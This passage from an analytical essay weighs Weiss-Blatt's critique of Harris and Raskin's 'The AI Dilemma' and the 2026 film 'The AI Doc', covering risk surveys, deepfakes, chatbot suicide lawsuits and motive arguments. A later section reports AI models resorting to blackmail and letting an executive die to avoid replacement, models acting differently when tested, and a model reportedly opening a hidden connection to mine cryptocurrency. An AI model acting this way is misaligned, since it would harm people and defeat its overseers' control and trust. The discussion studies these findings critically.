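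Estimates are lower when the question is about literal extinction by a set date. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave 0.38%. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. This is a lower bar than extinction, but the experts gave these frightening estimates without being asked to imagine a plane crash. AI Impacts has also announced results from its 2024 round, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

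### The technical claims she left alone

Harris later told Sam Harris, in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, that the talk "tried to show that we could predict the future". The talk's other claims deserve at least as much checking as the survey, but Weiss-Blatt does very little of it. She disputes only one technical claim, Google's statement that a model learned Bengali without training on it, and that claim isn't in the talk. Raskin's example was Persian, and he said that the model had seen many languages in training.

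The claim about emergent abilities was a fair summary of what many researchers believed in March 2023. Seven weeks later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of the sudden jumps came from the way the tests were scored. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. At 50% accuracy per digit, it gets about 3% of the answers right, and at 90%, about 59%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a leap on the test. The "boom" Raskin described was often a result of how performance was measured. This doesn't make the new abilities unreal, and it remains hard to predict when a model will become good enough to be useful or dangerous.

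The claim about theory of mind is the weakest technical one. The ages Raskin gave the models came from a February 2023 preprint by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, who gave the models stories in which a character holds a false belief. Later that month, before the talk, Tomer Ullman of Harvard showed that trivial changes to the stories, such as putting the hidden object in a transparent bag, made a model fail. Kosinski then made his test stricter. In the version he published in 2024, the November 2022 model, which Raskin had compared to a child of nearly nine, solved only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as a six-year-old. The ability was improving quickly, as Raskin said, but the ages were wrong, and passing a story test falls far short of the "strategy level" he described.

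Harris said that models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry" and that ChatGPT had given 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from hardware-store supplies. He named no study. The closest match is work by Kevin Jablonka and colleagues from that February, which found that GPT-3 could rival specialised chemistry models when data were scarce. But they had trained it further on chemical data, so it had not silently taught itself. Predicting the properties of molecules is also different from making a weapon. Harris's concern looks more reasonable now than it did then. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. But Harris had presented this danger as something that had already happened.

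### The forecasts

Raskin's claim that all content-based verification would break in 2023 was half right. Two weeks before the talk, the journalist Joseph Cox had used a cloned voice to get into his own bank account. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. But institutions kept relying on voices and faces. In July 2025, Sam Altman complained that some banks still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, though nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI.

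"The last human election" is harder to judge, because Raskin was talking about the elections after 2024. AI played a small part in that year's campaigns. A fake Biden voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary, and the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European elections. There is more evidence for the mechanism Raskin described, chatbots that persuade people one at a time. In a 2025 experiment in Nature, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger shift than campaign ads usually produce. But Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in Science the same month that training and prompting a model to persuade mattered more than making it bigger, which is evidence against Raskin's idea that whoever has the most computing power will win.

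The talk was right about mathematics. Raskin described a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected AI to score 52% on a set of competition problems after four years. AI passed 50% in about one year. He went too far in adding that it would probably reach 100% in 2023, when the best results were around 84%. But his larger point, that even people who know about exponential growth underestimate it, has held up since. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd himself, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a much harder test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

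*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. Weiss-Blatt never addressed this part of the talk, though a critic who calls the whole talk hype needs to address it.

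### Did the talk distract people?

Finally, Weiss-Blatt argues that the talk's sensationalism "distracts us from the actual issues of today and tomorrow", such as deepfakes and bias. Many researchers agree with her priorities. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed.

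But the speakers warned about the same thing. Raskin described a caller who records a few words from a child, then phones the parents in the child's voice to ask for a social security number. He said people had begun running such scams within a week of his thinking of it. Eleven days after the talk, the Federal Trade Commission warned American families about cloned voices in fake emergency calls.

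Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. In their experiments, published in 2025 and involving more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read about AI as an existential threat. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their bigger concern. The experiments covered only members of the public reading short texts, so they don't show whether legislators with limited time, or journalists with limited space, drop one problem for another.

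The talk contains better evidence for her charge than anything she quotes. In the Singju Post's transcript, Harris asks the audience to notice that "we have not been talking about chatbots". Later Raskin contrasts the national discussion he wants with "another sort of weird article" about a chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Both men thought the press focused too much on what chatbots said to people, which turned out to matter a great deal, and too little on the race between companies.

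In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a bot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discussed methods with him. Harris and Raskin's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, gave technical advice in both cases, even though the two had told their audience to ignore such harms. Raskin's "race to intimacy" now looks like the talk's best forecast about society, and his Snapchat test like an early warning.

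The Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI to the Justice Department in January 2025. In September, it ordered seven companies, including Snap, to explain how they protect children from companion chatbots. In October, California passed a law that requires such services to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. In November, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

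Harris was wrong to say that nothing companion apps such as Replika were doing was illegal. A month before the talk, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to children, under a law already in force. Garcia and the Raines also relied largely on ordinary product liability law in their lawsuits. These cases support Weiss-Blatt's April 2026 argument that existing laws already cover AI, although California evidently thought those laws left gaps.

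The lawsuits have not established what the chatbots caused. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide whether the bot caused her son's death. Weiss-Blatt's earlier objection about correlation and causation applies to these cases too. But a company can be at fault for the messages its product sends a suicidal child even if nobody can prove that the child would otherwise have lived.

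## Her charge that alarm is a business, and the 2026 film "The AI Doc"

Weiss-Blatt explains Harris's exaggerations by saying that alarm is his job. Her Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published on 14 April 2023, describes two ways of profiting from fear of AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, does "AI panic marketing". When he says the worst case is "lights out for all of us", he makes his company's software sound like the most powerful thing ever built, which appeals to recruits and investors. Harris and Yudkowsky do "panic-as-a-business". They have no chatbot to sell, so the panic is "their product, their main career, and their source of income". She thinks this is worse, because Altman at least has a real product.

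*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) gives another example of alarm as marketing. In July 2023, The New York Times profiled Anthropic as a company full of employees who worried obsessively about doom, and repeated the company's claim that its technique made chatbots misbehave less. The profile ran on the day Anthropic launched a new chatbot, Claude 2, which suited the company. But Altman's past is harder to explain as marketing. Weiss-Blatt quotes him saying in 2016 that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case the world ended, and that an AI attack was among the likelier causes. OpenAI had no commercial product until 2020, so in 2016 his fears could only have impressed donors and recruits.

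### The doomer checklist

The same article contains her definition of an AI doomer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, had asked whether he counted as one, since he worried about misinformation but doubted that robots would take over. Weiss-Blatt answered with a checklist. In her account, a doomer:

1. makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity;
2. doesn't bother with evidence for them;
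3. has watched or read too much science fiction;
4. says that AI's godlike power means it should be stopped;
5. thinks that only he and a few chosen people can stop it;
6. wants scared people to support his work, with money;
7. ignores trade-offs.

The item about trade-offs came from Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who later wrote the 2024 paper with her. She decided that Marcus isn't a doomer, because a doomer has to meet every criterion. Harris and Yudkowsky "meet all seven".

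Some of her list is a joke, and nobody can say how much science fiction is too much. But she uses the list to judge a named person, so it's fair to check whether he fits it. Judging by the March 2023 talk, Harris doesn't. He asked only for slower deployment, and he wanted a televised debate, which would be odd if he believed only a chosen few could help. Her better evidence is that he signed the pause letter, though the letter asked only for a temporary halt to training the most powerful models.

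Tristan Harris fits the label "doomer" better now. In the April 2026 conversation with Sam Harris that The Singju Post transcribed, he predicted that in the race between the United States and China, "AI will win". He urged people to resist the companies "if you want your children to live". When Sam Harris said that the two of them shared the "very worried/doomer case" to some degree, Tristan Harris objected only to the word "doomer", saying that a person who worries about a nuclear plant melting down is "a safety person".

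### The money

The charge that alarm is a business needs financial evidence, and at first Weiss-Blatt offered almost none. She titled the blog post announcing her critique of the talk "The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business", but the three complaints she listed there (monstrous AI, dubious survey statistics and distraction from real issues) were not about money.

Her April 2026 review of "The AI Doc" correctly reports a $500,000 grant to the Center from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter. Future of Life Institute's *Center for Humane Technology* (2023) lists that amount for policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community" ("xrisk" is short for existential risk).

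The institute published that page on 19 October 2023, seven months after the talk. It may have agreed to the grant earlier, but Harris and Raskin were already preparing their presentation in January. The grant is good evidence of an alliance that followed the talk, but it does little to explain why they gave the talk.

The grant's stated purpose is more informative than its amount. Most recipients in Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* received general support or money for a particular project, including AI Impacts, which ran the survey that Harris quoted. Only the Center's entry mentions messaging. The institute was paying the Center, in part, to help people who worry about extinction agree on what to say. Weiss-Blatt is right that this is "not a neutral player".

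She hasn't shown that Harris depends on this money. Half a million dollars might be a large or small part of the Center's budget. American nonprofits have to disclose their revenue and the pay of their top staff in public tax filings, but her review gives neither figure for the Center. Harris also had a career as a critic of social media before he took up AI. He does make a living from warning people about technology, but people at cancer charities also make a living from warning people about cancer.

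Weiss-Blatt's reporting includes activists who earn nothing from alarm. In December 2025 she wrote about Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members believed that OpenAI was going to kill everyone. She described it as volunteer-run and, unlike much of the movement, without rich donors. One founder had delivered food for DoorDash and spent four months in a homeless shelter. He had assaulted another member, and the group feared he might attack AI company employees, so she presented the case as a warning that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise people. But it also shows that people can hold these beliefs while making great personal sacrifices, so an income isn't needed to explain them.

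Warnings of AI doom do not seem to have persuaded much of the public. Reletter's directory entry for her newsletter, *AI PANIC*, lists a 2026 issue headed "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". If that is right, the business must depend on a few large donors. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors name the biggest as the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin, who gave the Future of Life Institute $665.8 million in Shiba Inu, a joke currency.

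### "The AI Doc"

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's film "The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist" opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks people in AI whether this is a good time to have a child. He first interviews people who expect disaster, and they terrify him. His wife tells him to find hope, so he turns to optimists such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He also interviews Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The third act is about the race between the companies, which Harris considers "the only story that matters".

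Weiss-Blatt argues that the film puts Harris midway between the doomers and the accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible, and then gradually adopts his view. The film ends with his call to action and a QR code for a campaign website. In a comment below her review, she adds that the site recruits people to the Center's movement and uses material from the Future of Life Institute. According to a footnote, the producers said on the Center's podcast that Harris had approached them after ChatGPT came out, and that "The AI Dilemma" persuaded them to make their next film about AI.

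This is the best part of her review. Harris helped to start the film and supplied its ending, so he is a poor choice for the reasonable man in the middle. He is open about wanting the film to change minds. He told the Associated Press that he hoped it would be "An Inconvenient Truth" or "The Social Dilemma" for AI, and he told Sam Harris that its inspiration was "The Day After". But he evidently didn't control it, since he complained that it leaves out a point he considers critical, that AI's benefits can't prevent its harms but a bad enough harm would wipe out the benefits.

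Her charge of false balance is weaker. She defines it as presenting two views as equally valid when the evidence "overwhelmingly supports one side". Her example is that the film pairs Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, with Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She could not have made the same joke about Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Her 2024 paper quotes both of them warning about existential risk. Surveys show that AI researchers disagree about extinction, and the film reflects that disagreement by giving time to both sides.

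Her complaint that Roher hardly challenges anyone is better founded, and many other reviewers share it. But one reviewer she quotes writes that the first half plays like "an overlong advertisement for the technology", so Roher was apparently as gentle with the people selling AI as with the people afraid of it.

Weiss-Blatt can push a good point too far, as she does with Harris's remark to Glenn Beck. In the film, Roher hopes that AI might help his father, who has cancer, and Harris looks moved. Weiss-Blatt contrasts this with what Harris told Beck, a conservative talk-show host, in 2023. Harris said that his own mother had died of cancer, but that he "wouldn't take that trade" if an AI could cure her and the world went extinct a year later. She presents this as an argument against looking to AI for help with cancer. But Harris was rejecting a cure that would be followed by extinction, and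 hardly anybody would accept one on that condition. The condition is what deserves criticism, because he gave Beck no reason to think that curing cancer requires an AI nobody can control, when a specialised drug-discovery program might do. The remark is also a poor fit for her checklist, since it is about a trade-off, however lopsided.

### Did the model learn blackmail "on its own"?

Weiss-Blatt says the film contains three falsehoods, about AI regulation, the water that data centres use, and a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Harris also likes to cite. The researchers gave AI models access to a fictional company's email. Some messages revealed that the company was going to replace each model, and others contained personal information that the model could use against an executive. Harris says models from several companies resorted to blackmail 79% to 96% of the time. Fortune (2025) reported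 that most of the models were willing to let the executive die in a harsher scenario, but that models at the time were not in a position to do such things outside a test.

In the film, Roher asks, "And nobody taught it to do that?" Jeffrey Ladish, who works with Harris's Center and with Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, replies, "No, it learned to do that on its own." Weiss-Blatt calls this misleading and refers readers to the article "AI Blackmail: Fact-Checking a Misleading Narrative". She writes that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before it blackmailed anyone.

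She is right about the prompts. An online discussion, *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, quotes Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, as saying he got the result by "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". A search like that can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not that it is likely to try it in ordinary use. If someone tests 300 scenarios and keeps the worst, the model could resort to blackmail in 96% of runs of that scenario and never in the other 299.

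But Lynch added that he was shocked to find the same prompts worked on every other frontier model. Nobody had adjusted the prompts to suit those models. That makes the result more worrying than if the prompts had worked only on the model they were tuned for, which would have shown little about models in general.

The researchers also wanted the result to be memorable. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". This remark supports Weiss-Blatt's charge more than anything she quotes in her review, but it doesn't make the experiment worthless. The title of a post responding to the study, *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, gives the usual defence, and carmakers learn a lot by driving cars into walls. But carmakers tell people that the crash was a test,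 while Ladish's answer leaves out that the experiment was contrived.

Anthropic published its own explanation in May 2026, too late for the film or the review. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training for the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of it had consisted of ordinary chats, where a model can only talk. When the experiment let a model act, the model fell back on the text from which it had first learned language. The researchers think it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, most likely because it had learned from science fiction.

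They have some evidence for this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also trained a model on documents about the character they wanted it to have and on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they had not written the stories to be about blackmail.

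Ladish was right that nobody set out to teach the model blackmail, but wrong to say "on its own". The model learned from people's writing, and its makers had not yet taught it to behave differently when it could take actions. Weiss-Blatt is right to call the film's version misleading, but her word "debunked" goes too far, because the behaviour was real and Anthropic changed its training to get rid of it.

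Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that people at the White House dismiss the blackmail study by saying "you're coaxing the model". Weiss-Blatt makes the same objection, though he didn't mention her in that exchange. He acknowledged that Anthropic had since greatly reduced the behaviour, then said that models now detect when they are being tested and act differently. He went on to describe a model that the Chinese company Alibaba was training, which he said opened a hidden connection to the outside world and began mining cryptocurrency. If his account is accurate, this is a better example, since nobody designed a scenario to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't answer the objection to the blackmail study.

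His distrust of good test results has more support. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone. In situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

### Who profits from saying so?

Harris also argues from motive, and his case against AI optimists resembles Weiss-Blatt's charge that he is in the business of selling alarm. He told Sam Harris that some optimists "are lying" and are building bunkers while they promise abundance. He cited Upton Sinclair's observation that people won't question something when their salary depends on not seeing it, and said that anyone whose business is selling optimism can't speak about the risks.

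A motive can't make a claim false. If you think there is a 5% chance that AI is as dangerous as Harris believes, how much his warning should change your estimate depends on how often he would give it anyway. If he would raise the alarm 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't, hearing him should raise your estimate to about 14%. If he would raise it 90% of the time either way, because alarm pays his salary, you learn nothing from his warning, and your estimate should stay at 5% rather than fall. Even if Weiss-Blatt is completely right about his motives, she has only shown that we need other evidence.

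A better version of her argument doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) compares AI safety researchers to doctoral students who have wasted their time unless they find a statistically significant correlation. A researcher who finds that a model plots against people gets funding and attention, while a finding that models are just computing infrastructure won't reach the front page of The Wall Street Journal. This comparison fits the hundreds of prompts well. It is a reason to ask how many scenarios the researchers tried and what happened in the dull ones, which is more useful than asking who pays them.

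Warnings from inside the companies are harder for Weiss-Blatt to explain. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had been saying much the same since 2023, so the attention Coxon got doesn't show how strong the argument is. Still, Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to say this, so the motive can't have been to protect a salary.

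Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't make their living from panic, and a slowdown could delay the products their salaries depend on. Weiss-Blatt could still call the letter panic marketing, since many employees own shares and a warning about runaway progress makes their companies sound formidable. She could also suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that hold back their rivals. Either might be true of some signatories. But if asking for a slowdown and opposing one both count as signs of greed, we can't use greed to decide which warnings to believe. The letter shows that the worry extends well beyond people who campaign for a living, though the number of signatures doesn't establish whether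 the worry is justified.

The test also applies to Weiss-Blatt, who used to do public relations for technology companies. Reletter lists only free issues of her newsletter, so it probably earns her little. But her reputation depends on there being a panic to expose, so she has a stake in the dispute over AI's dangers, as Harris does.

Her co-authors on the 2024 paper had employers with a stake in the argument. Thierer worked at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, and Taylor Barkley was director of public policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. Both organisations' work is easier if legislators see fears about AI as a "technopanic". These affiliations appear on the paper's first page and don't make its quotations less accurate. But Weiss-Blatt wrote in her review of the film that "background checks matter", and by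 that standard her readers should also ask who funds the two institutes.
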